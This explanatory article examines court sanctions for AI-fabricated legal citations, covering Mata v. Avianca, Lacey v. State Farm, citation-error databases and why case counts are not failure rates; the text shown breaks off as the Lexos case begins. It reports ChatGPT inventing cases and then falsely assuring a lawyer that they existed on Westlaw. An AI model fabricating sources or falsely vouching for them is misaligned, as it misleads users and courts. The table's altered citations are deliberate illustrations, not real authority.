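# Court sanctions for AI-fabricated citations: what the cases show about how AI tools fail in professional use

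## Legal citations, the duty to check them, and the first ChatGPT case

An AI citation error is a false reference to legal authority in a court filing, generated by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The reference may name a case that does not exist, or credit a real case with words or a ruling it does not contain. Since 2023 courts have issued well over two thousand decisions about such filings, most of them in the United States. Some filings came from lawyers and others from self-represented litigants (parties without a lawyer). A court that finds misconduct can impose a sanction, a penalty that ranges from a reprimand to loss of the case.

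The decisions are also an unusually good record of how AI tools fail at work. Unlike most people who get a false answer from a chatbot, a litigant has an opponent with a reason to check it. The judge may then question the filer under oath and publish the findings.

### The parts of a citation

A typical American citation looks like this: *In re Deepwater Horizon*, 857 F.3d 246, 250 (5th Cir. 2017).

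The case name comes first ("in re" is Latin for "in the matter of"), followed by where the decision is published. "F.3d" stands for the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, the printed volumes that collect decisions of the federal courts of appeals. The decision begins on page 246 of volume 857. The next number, 250, is the specific page the writer is citing, which lawyers call a pincite. The brackets contain the court and the year. The court here is the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The sentence before the citation states the proposition that the case is supposed to support.

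The real decision, *In re Deepwater Horizon* (Judge Davis, 2017), concerns a shrimp processor called Crystal Seafood. The company collected $1,034,228.42 from the settlement fund for the 2010 BP oil spill after swearing that it was not a "failed business". The court held that this was fraud and that Crystal had to repay the money. It also held that Crystal could not appeal on behalf of two of its officers, Victor and Christopher Tran, who were personally liable for the same sum and had not appealed. A lawyer could therefore cite the case to show that a company may not appeal on behalf of officers who were free to appeal themselves.

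Common-law countries such as the United States and England depend on references like this because much of their law exists only in past decisions. Lower courts must follow the rulings of the courts above them, so a lawyer who wants a judge to apply a rule has to show which decision established it. The citation lets the judge and the opponent find the passage and check whether it applies. When the citation is false, the opponent pays for the search and the court wastes time on it. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the ruling in the first ChatGPT case to draw wide attention, describes other, less obvious harms. The client may miss out on arguments that real precedents would have supported, judges see their names on opinions they never wrote, and a future litigant may defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

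### How a language model produces a citation

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which a program adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The trained model contains these weights but no library of documents, so it cannot consult case reports unless someone connects it to a search tool.

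Language models can easily imitate legal citations because lawyers and courts have written them in the same fixed pattern millions of times. A volume number comes before "F.3d" and a page number after it, followed by a court and a year that fit the volume. For a famous case, the training text repeats the same name and numbers so often that the most probable continuation is usually the true one. For an obscure case, or a point that no court has decided, the model still produces a plausible name and numbers, each fitting what came before, but the citation as a whole refers to nothing. The common term for such fluent but false output is hallucination. A model generates true and false citations by the same steps, so a reader can't tell them apart by their wording.

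Castel's opinion contains good evidence of this. He looked up what the printed volumes hold at the places that ChatGPT's invented text cited. In eight instances he names the real case there and its year, and the false citation gives the correct year every time. In four of them it also gives the correct court. Two other errors are equally good evidence. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is a real Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, but the false text placed it at 516 F.3d 1237, which has the right volume number but the wrong series. The text also moved a bankruptcy case, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, from volume 330 of one series to volume 330 of another. These few citations come from one lawyer's session, but they look like the work of a system that had learned which numbers, courts and dates tend to go together and could not check any of them.

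Retrieval should make invented cases rarer. A system with retrieval first searches a collection of documents, then gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them. The model can copy a citation from a real document, and the product can link the user to that document. But the search may return the wrong case, and the model still writes its own description of what the case decided, which may be wrong. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, cites earlier tests of legal research tools in which retrieval reduced wrong answers without eliminating them.

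Their example shows how a genuine source can mislead. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A system finds Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit, and answers yes. The rule is real and covers appeal deadlines, but it does not govern this case because the next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

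### Five kinds of error

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in real filings into five kinds. An *invented case* is a citation that matches no real decision. In a *case-name mismatch*, a real volume-and-page reference carries the name of a different case. A *wrong page reference* leads to the right case but to a page without the cited passage. A *false quotation* quotes words that the decision does not contain, and a *misrepresented authority* is a real decision cited for something it does not say. One citation can contain several of these errors.

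The table below alters the sample citation in each way. It assumes that the passage about the Trans is on page 250.

| Kind of error | The sample, altered | What a reader must open to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *In re Gulf Shrimp Processors*, 1257 F.3d 246, 250 (5th Cir. 2017) | Any case database, searched by number and by name. The name is made up, and the third series of the *Federal Reporter* stops at volume 999. |
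| Case-name mismatch | *Brown v. Parker Drilling Offshore Corp.*, 857 F.3d 246, 250 (5th Cir. 2017) | The first page of the decision at 857 F.3d 246. *Brown* is a real Fifth Circuit case, but its address is 410 F.3d 166 and its year is 2005. |
| Wrong page reference | *In re Deepwater Horizon*, 857 F.3d 246, 290 (5th Cir. 2017) | A copy that shows the reporter's page numbers. Page 290 lies well past the end of this short opinion. |
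| False quotation | Crystal "lacks standing to defend the rights of the Trans." *In re Deepwater Horizon*, 857 F.3d 246, 250 (5th Cir. 2017) | The full text, searched for the exact words. The court wrote "champion", not "defend". |
| Misrepresented authority | A company may appeal for its officers whenever their interests coincide. *In re Deepwater Horizon*, 857 F.3d 246, 250 (5th Cir. 2017) | The opinion itself, read closely enough to follow the reasoning. The court also required a genuine obstacle to the officers' own appeal, and found none. |

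Checking takes more work further down the table, but even the errors in the upper rows can be misjudged. The legal research site Midpage lists 857 F.3d 246 as *Freeh v. Lake Eugenie Land & Development* because the same appeal has two captions. A reader who expected *Deepwater Horizon* could easily report a mismatch where there is none. An invented case can also have a citation that leads to a real decision. The citation for the best-known fake, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, pointed to a page in the middle of an unrelated decision. *Varghese* still counts as an invented case because no decision has that name.

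Page references raise a different difficulty. The Fifth Circuit's free copy of *Deepwater Horizon* numbers its pages from 1 to 10 and does not show where the printed volume's pages begin. With that copy alone, a reader can confirm that the passage about the Trans exists, but not that it is on page 250. This category also has the thinnest evidence of the five. The real filing that Liu and colleagues give as their example contained no page references, and the court warned the lawyer to supply them.

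A keyword search can fail to expose a misrepresented authority. The words "their interests coincide" appear in the *Deepwater Horizon* opinion as half of a two-part test, so a hurried check would seem to confirm the false statement in the last row.

A real brief misused this citation in a very similar way. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five further misstatements in a reply brief that a lawyer had drafted largely or wholly with AI. Three of the 21 entries cite *In re Deepwater Horizon*, 857 F.3d 246, 250. According to the brief, the Fifth Circuit warned there that courts must not "act as advocates" when they impose sanctions, said that due process requires notice and a hearing first, and rejected informal notice as a substitute for proper procedure. The name, volume, page, court and year are all correct, but the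 opinion has nothing to do with procedure for sanctions. It does contain the phrase "act as an effective advocate", in the discussion of who may appeal for whom, so here too a search for "advocate" would have found a match.

In another entry on the list, the brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision that reversed sanctions, but the court had affirmed them.

Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attached to real cases, which are harder to spot than fake cases. That may well be the trend, but lawyers were citing fake cases and misusing real ones from the start. The fake cases in the 2023 *Mata* filing got the attention, but Castel found that nearly all of the genuine authorities in it also did not support what the lawyers cited them for.

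### The duty to check

Existing law already made all of this punishable. In civil cases in the federal trial courts, the main provision is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants, regardless of who or what drafted the text. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not "existing law" and cannot support an argument for changing the law either. A person can also violate the rule after filing by continuing to advocate a paper after learning that it is wrong.

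Rule 11 works differently depending on who raises the problem. An opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, after which the court can punish a filing that was objectively unreasonable. A judge can also act alone by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why a penalty should not follow. Because this route has no 21-day grace period, the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, requires the judge to find subjective bad faith, a state of mind worse than carelessness. In either case, the penalty can be no greater than deterrence requires, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

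Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46(c) similarly lets courts of appeals discipline a lawyer for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar or for breaking a court rule. Any court also has inherent power, which is the authority to punish abuse of its own process without a statute that says so. The leading case on inherent power is *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), which has itself been the subject of an AI citation error. A plaintiff attributed to *Chambers* a sentence about inherent power that the decision does not contain, one of the false quotations that Liu and colleagues collected.

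Lawyers also answer to the bodies that license them. New York's Rule 3.3, which follows a national model, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, which writes the model rules that most states have adapted, applied them to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers must review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court. Supervising lawyers must make sure that the people under them do the same. The opinion is advice and does not bind courts. Professional conduct rules do not apply to people who represent themselves, whose duty comes from Rule 11 and the court's inherent power.

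The Fifth Circuit published a draft rule that would have required every filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI in a document or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. It received thirteen comments, many objecting that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead. Judge Elrod recounted this history when fining a lawyer $2,500 under the existing rules.

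### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022 over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airline liability. Mata's side needed legal authority for the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

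Steven Schwartz of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman did the research. He had practised for about thirty years, only in state courts, and was not admitted to practise in this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers. The firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was "a super search engine", but the version available to him in early 2023 did not run searches.

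Castel's opinion quotes Schwartz's prompts. In the first, Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit under the Convention. ChatGPT replied, misleadingly, that the answer depended on the law of the country where the suit was filed, then asserted that bankruptcy does suspend the limit. It cited no cases. Schwartz next asked for case law "in support" of that position, then for "specific holdings", then for "more cases". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." In none of the quoted prompts did Schwartz ask whether the position was right.

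LoDuca filed the result on March 1, 2023, under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style ("I was basically looking for a flow") and had not opened any of the cases. Schwartz had not read them in full, because ChatGPT had supplied only summaries and excerpts. He confirmed two of its cases in the firm's research service. He also looked for *Varghese*, the main one, and could not find it, but it is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before or after the March filing.

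Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and named seven. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz unread. Schwartz read it and, by his own account, thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. Neither man withdrew anything. On April 11 and 12 Castel, whose own search had also failed, ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was actually Schwartz who was.

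On April 25 LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written. Attached to it was the supposed text of every decision but one, attributed to an unnamed "online database". Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion refers to Susan Varghese's claim for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes the claims of an Anish Varghese whom an airline denied boarding because of overbooking, and stops without a conclusion. Another fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. The *Varghese* panel included a Fifth Circuit judge on an Eleventh Circuit case, but this is a less useful sign of fabrication because, as Elrod noted, that judge does sometimes sit there as a visitor.

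At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. The answer was worthless as a check because ChatGPT looked nothing up. It produced the answer the same way it had produced the cases, by continuing the text.

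Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. In his affidavit of May 25, the first admission that the cases were bogus, he presented ChatGPT's answer as the reason he had trusted them. In a declaration of June 6, he said he had asked only after the May 4 order to show cause, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith, along with Schwartz's statement that ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research. At the June 8 hearing, Schwartz conceded that ChatGPT had been all of his research.

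Because Castel had raised the issue of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith before imposing them, and he assessed each lawyer separately. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing, had sworn to an affidavit without any basis for knowing it was true, and had lied about the vacation. Castel based his finding against Schwartz on conscious avoidance, the rule that a person who knows a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet. Castel said that "poor and sloppy research" alone would have been merely unreasonable, and that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up in March or April. The case therefore does not establish that filing an invented citation is in itself bad faith.

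On June 22 the judge ordered the two lawyers and the firm to pay $5,000 between them. In setting the amount, he considered the publicity, the lawyers' remorse and their clean records. They also had to send the ruling, with a letter, to Mata and to each judge falsely identified as the author of one of the six opinions they now admitted were fake. He did not order an apology, because a compelled apology is not sincere, or further training, because the firm had already arranged it. Avianca had not asked for its legal costs, and he awarded none. The lawyers whom Schwartz and the firm had hired for the sanctions proceedings mistakenly listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief, but caught the mistake themselves.

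The firm said it would comply but disputed the finding of bad faith. It said it had made "a good-faith mistake in failing to believe" that technology could make up cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel dismissed Mata's lawsuit because it was filed too late.

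## Reading the case counts: what the record includes and leaves out

On June 14, 2023, eight days before Castel ruled in *Mata*, the court in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* found several fake citations and quotations in a self-represented litigant's filing and surmised that AI had generated them. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) picked out the ruling from the AI Hallucination Cases database, a public list that Damien Charlotin began compiling in April 2025. Charlotin is a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, and most published figures on AI citation errors come from his database.

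### What gets an entry

According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin started the list because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a real problem in law and found little data. He collects decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, whether or not the party was penalized. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he makes some exceptions, at his discretion, for decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. The rule excludes false citations that no judge wrote about or connected to AI.

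For each entry he records the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the kind of error, the outcome and any sum of money. Of the fifty newest entries at the end of May 2026, dated May 19 to May 29, twelve ended in a warning, eleven list no outcome, and five were orders to show cause, which means the court had not yet decided on a penalty. The total is therefore not a count of sanctions. Three of the fifty have "(2)" after the case name, apparently because the same dispute already had an entry, so the total also exceeds the number of disputes.

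The commercial databases Lexis and Westlaw put a warning on decisions that discuss suspect citations, and these warnings provide a rough check on the case counts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared the number of warnings with the number of Charlotin's American entries in early June 2026.

| Source | US decisions | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
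| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

The federal figures are within about 12% of one another, but Charlotin lists more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw. The federal count is therefore fairly reliable, while the state count depends heavily on which list is used. If someone matched the three lists entry by entry, they could use the overlap to estimate how many written decisions all three miss.

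### Rapid growth, then a possible decline

The database had 149 entries in early June 2025, 39 of them new in May. It had 719 by January 2026, when Social Science Space published *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), and 1,522 at the end of May 2026. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) put the total at 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026. Robert reported the newest figure, 2,334, on November 23, 2026.

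The pace may now be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to the article's date. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

However, the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Demir's figures imply that 939 entries date from before 2026, but the database had only 719 entries in January, so Charlotin must have added at least 220 older decisions later. Likewise, the November figures imply that roughly 1,700 of the decisions now listed date from before June, but the page showed only 1,522 at the end of May. If the third-quarter count is missing as large a share of its decisions as the January total was, it will end up higher than the first quarter's current count. But Charlotin may be adding decisions faster now, in which case the decline is real.

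Claims of steady growth need similar caution. Liu and colleagues merged Charlotin's data with their own search, identified more than 1,000 filings and described the number as growing steadily. But their chart shows a running total, which cannot fall even when new filings become less frequent.

### Countries, parties, tools and money

On October 12, 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries, or 68%, were American. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, produced that figure and the other October counts below by counting entries in the database's public download. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is strong because court information is more accessible in the United States. Coverage elsewhere can depend on a single contributor. Six of the fifty entries from late May are Canadian, and all six list Courtready as their source.

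Different inclusion rules also produce different totals. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list, which reached 100 entries in October and includes suspected and disputed errors (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A month later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The Bureau covered only one year and left out Scotland, but it also counted undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. In one of its cases, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, a use unrelated to legal citations.

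In Vaquill's recount, 885 of the American entries involve self-represented litigants and 587 involve lawyers, a split of about 60 to 40. UNC Law Library reported the same split in June. The fifty late-May entries, including a few from other countries, split 30 to 20. On Lee's British list, 64% of entries involve people or companies without outside lawyers, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that such figures describe the collection and do not show which group makes more errors.

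Most entries do not name the AI tool. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Vaquill found a named tool in 117. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's or Lexis's.

These numbers are not enough to rank the tools by reliability. ChatGPT may appear most often because it makes more errors or because more people use it, and nobody knows how many filings were written with each tool. The 80% of cases that don't name a tool may also differ from the rest, since a court often learns which tool was used only when the filer admits to using it. The numbers do show that buying a specialist legal product doesn't eliminate the risk.

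The money column is also easy to misread. Vaquill's median of $3,000 covers only the 158 lawyer entries with a sum above one dollar. The other 429 have no such sum, so the typical lawyer entry records no payment. The sums include both fines and orders to pay the opponent's legal fees. The largest sum, $110,204.38, was in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*.

### From invented cases to subtler errors

Charlotin sorts errors into fabricated material, false quotes and misrepresented authority. Fabricated material includes invented statutes and exhibits as well as invented cases. He has no separate label for a case-name mismatch or a wrong page reference.

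These data give some support to Judge Elrod's impression that the problem now often involves real cases. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Of the fifty entries from late May 2026, 36 include a false quotation or misrepresented authority, but most of those also include fabricated material. In all, 42 entries include something fabricated, six contain only the subtler errors, and two do not specify the kind of error. Demonstrating a shift would require the same breakdown for each year.

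AI tools that retrieve sources can copy real citations, and a quick lookup before filing catches an invented case, but neither ensures that the brief describes the cited case correctly.

Such a shift would also reduce the number of entries, even if the number of errors stayed the same. An opponent who looks up an invented case finds nothing, and most judges now recognise that as a sign of AI. When a brief misdescribes a real case, the opponent has to read the case to notice. Even then, the judge may take the error for a lawyer's ordinary exaggeration, and if the decision does not mention AI, Charlotin does not count it. Part of the 2026 decline could therefore reflect errors becoming harder to recognise.

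### Do small firms make more errors?

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, is the most detailed study of the lawyers in the database. She started with the American entries as of October 9, 2025, set aside 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, and kept the 117 involving lawyers or paralegals. She then dropped one duplicate and two cases that actually concerned self-represented litigants, which left 114 cases dating from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the court orders, looked up dockets where necessary, and identified each lawyer's firm and its size. When a lawyer had no website, she sometimes had to guess that the lawyer practiced alone.

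Some cases involved several firms, so the study covers 129 firms and government offices. Sixty-five were solo practices and 51 had between 2 and 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The filing came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35, while the other 15 fit neither category. Courts named the AI tool in their orders in only 34 cases. It was ChatGPT in 18 of those, followed by Westlaw's AI tools in six. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days.

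The 90% figure means little without knowing how much of the work small firms do. Pfefferkorn notes that solo and small practices dominate the American profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. If, for illustration, they wrote 75% of all lawyers' filings, a filing from a small firm would be three times as likely to end up in the sample as one from a larger firm. At 85%, the ratio would be about 1.6, and at 90% there would be no difference.

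Any real difference could have several causes. Small firms may use AI more because they have fewer people to share the work. They may also miss more errors, since a solo lawyer has no colleague to read the draft. Liu and colleagues cite several filers who told courts they didn't have time to check. Small firms may also get caught more often, especially when they sue companies whose lawyers check every citation. But large firms tend to face well-funded opponents too, so they could be the ones caught more often. Pfefferkorn's data can't separate these explanations.

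The high share of plaintiffs has the same problem. It may partly reflect firm size, since large firms more often defend companies than sue them.

### Why a count is not a failure rate

A false citation has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry. The number of recorded cases is, roughly, a product of five factors:

*recorded cases = filings × share using AI × share of those with an error × share of errors detected × share of detected errors written up*

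The table below uses invented numbers to show how the total can double in two very different ways.

| | First year | Later year: more AI use | Later year: closer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share using AI | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those with an error | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Share of errors detected | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of detected errors written up | 50% | 50% | 50% |
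| Filings with an AI error | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Recorded cases** | **200** | **400** | **400** |

Suppose the number of recorded cases rises from 200 to 400. One possible cause is that four times as many people use AI while each filing written with it is half as likely to contain an error, so the courts receive twice as many bad filings. Another is that the tools and the number of bad filings haven't changed, but judges and opponents notice more of them. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell which had happened, and might conclude that the models had got worse. A falling total is just as ambiguous, so the quarterly figures cannot confirm Charlotin's view that better models explain the decline.

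Charlotin also told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The number is small compared with all litigation. In June 2026, his list had roughly 720 federal decisions from a three-year period in which people filed about 450,000 federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. That is about one decision for every 600 cases. But the ratio could be low because errors are rare or because courts rarely notice them and write about them.

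The record is much better evidence of how errors happen than of how often they happen. Even if many other cases go undetected, one well-documented decision is enough to prove that a particular failure can occur with a particular tool, and often to show how the people who should have caught it missed it. Patterns across decisions are weaker evidence, because they may only reflect which errors get caught.

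### What researchers have measured

Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on the first two factors. Filings have grown considerably, particularly from people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026) found in *The New Pro Se* that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of federal civil cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.9% after it. Their new cases rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423.

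Each case also produces more paperwork. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted docket entries, the items a court logs as a case proceeds. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI arrived. Some entries are the court's own orders, but if the litigants' filings grew in proportion, that alone would more than double their recorded cases of fabricated citations.

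Both papers also estimate how many complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, contain AI-written text. Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. The score combines three features that researchers associate with AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and frequent use of words common in AI output. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of later complaints that scored above a threshold and subtracted the share of earlier ones that did. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints, 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, and 9.8 points overall.

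Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, including filings by both lawyers and self-represented litigants. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in the first months of 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms can't explain the rise. With 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The sample also contains too few self-represented filings. It comes from an archive of documents uploaded by users of a browser extension, who are often lawyers and journalists. If self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

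These estimates are only a rough guide to the share of filings in which AI could have introduced citation errors. A detector misses lawyers who take a case from ChatGPT but write the paragraph themselves, and it flags those who used AI only to improve the wording. Most arguments about case law also appear in later briefs, which neither study sampled. Still, in Cohen-Sasson's study, the freely written complaints that were flagged had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the unflagged ones, so they offer more opportunities for error.

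Greater use of AI does not seem to explain all of the growth in the database. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of complaints with AI text tripled in Shah and Levy's sample, while Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose almost fifteenfold, from 14 to 207. The samples are small and the documents differ, but the gap is large. Some of the growth probably came from judges and opponents having learned what to look for. Charlotin also started collecting only in April 2025, so he had to find the older decisions after the fact.

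The last two factors, detection and writing up, are almost entirely unmeasured. UNC Law Library notes that the public sees only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it. Some noticed errors never lead to a decision. For example, a filer who withdraws a paper within Rule 11's 21-day grace period may leave no trace in the database. Pfefferkorn left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion. In March 2026 Oliver Roberts proposed that courts report AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). This would make the count of sanctions more complete but would not reveal errors that nobody noticed.

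To find out how many filings contain an AI citation error, researchers would have to draw filings at random and check every citation. No such audit of court filings appears to exist, and Shah and Levy list measuring hallucinated citations as future work. For scientific papers, Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors.

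An audit of court filings would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because citation errors predate it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 federal court order that discussed a made-up citation, and their checking system found several errors in state supreme court briefs written before language models came into use.

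## Tracing how false citations got into filings

Several people usually handle a false citation before a judge reads it. Someone prompts a model, copies its output into a draft and sends the draft to a colleague for review. A lawyer then signs and files the document, and the opposing lawyers read it. Any of these people, or the judge, would catch nearly every kind of error if they looked up and read the cited decision.

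Only the signer has a clear duty to check the citations. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), three appeals judges said the violation occurs "at the point of signing and filing", regardless of who or what wrote the text. Opposing lawyers have a motive to check but no similar duty, and judges may not have time.

A series of checks protects a filing only if people carry them out independently. Suppose a drafter, a reviewer and a signer would each catch 80% of false citations if they looked. If all three look, 0.8% of the false citations get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the reviewer and the signer don't look because they assume the drafter did, 20% get through. If the drafter also leaves the checking to someone else, all of the false citations get through.

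### One outline, two firms: *Lacey v. State Farm*

That last situation arose in April 2025, in Jackie Lacey's suit against her insurer, State Farm. The two sides disputed whether State Farm could withhold internal claims records as privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle such disputes, and he asked each side for an extra brief. Sworn statements from three of Lacey's lawyers are attached to his sanctions order in the Central District of California (2025), so the error is unusually easy to trace.

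Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a different trial, set to start the day the brief was due. To save time, he researched the issue with CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, both made for lawyers, and with Google's Gemini. He turned the results into an outline. On April 9 he emailed it to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at K&L Gates, the other firm on the case, without mentioning that he had used AI, and they did not ask whether he had.

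Vahedy, an associate, wrote the draft. He had once worked at Ellis George and assumed the outline's citations were "already cite checked". He verified the cases he found himself on Westlaw but not the ones from Copeland. Keech, a partner, gave high-level comments and "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland said his firm would finalize and file the brief, and he too assumed the citations had been checked.

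As a safeguard, K&L Gates blocked CoCounsel and similar tools for lawyers who had not completed the firm's own training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The block worked as intended, but the false citations reached the firm by email.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. State Farm's lawyers could not point this out, because both sides filed on the same day and Wilner had not provided for replies. He caught the problem himself, only because he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and went to Westlaw to read more. He could not find *Booth v. Allstate* or a long quotation the brief attributed to *National Steel Products*. He wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

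Wilner emailed the lawyers about those two citations around 4 p.m. Two hours later they filed a new version that replaced both but left in about half a dozen other errors, evidently including a second invented case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*. Vahedy explained by email that the two references "were inadvertently included". Wilner thought this resubmission was perhaps the worst failure. The lawyers knew by then that two citations in a ten-page brief were false, and they had not checked the rest.

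They finally did so after he issued an order to show cause. Each of the three swore that he had personally checked every citation, but their lists of corrections are nearly identical and share some mistakes. All three lists put the *National Steel* passage on page 477, although Wilner had found it on page 483 and said so in his order three days earlier. All three also offer *Boone v. Vanliner*, a real Ohio decision, as proper support for one point, but place it in volume 9 of a series instead of volume 91. These look like ordinary human slips, but they suggest that the lists were partly copied from a single check, which fits Copeland's statement that he had compared findings with his colleagues.

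The case is poor evidence against any particular product because Copeland had used three tools and could not say which had produced the errors, or whether he had introduced some himself when he transcribed his notes. The two firms had to pay $31,100, and Lacey lost the dispute over the records.

### Five signatures: *Lexos v. Overstock*

More is known about the prompts in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (District of Kansas, 2026). Lexos sued Overstock over patents on changing a cursor's appearance. Lexos's technical expert had used only half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony. Lexos needed legal authority to argue that such a mistake does not justify exclusion.

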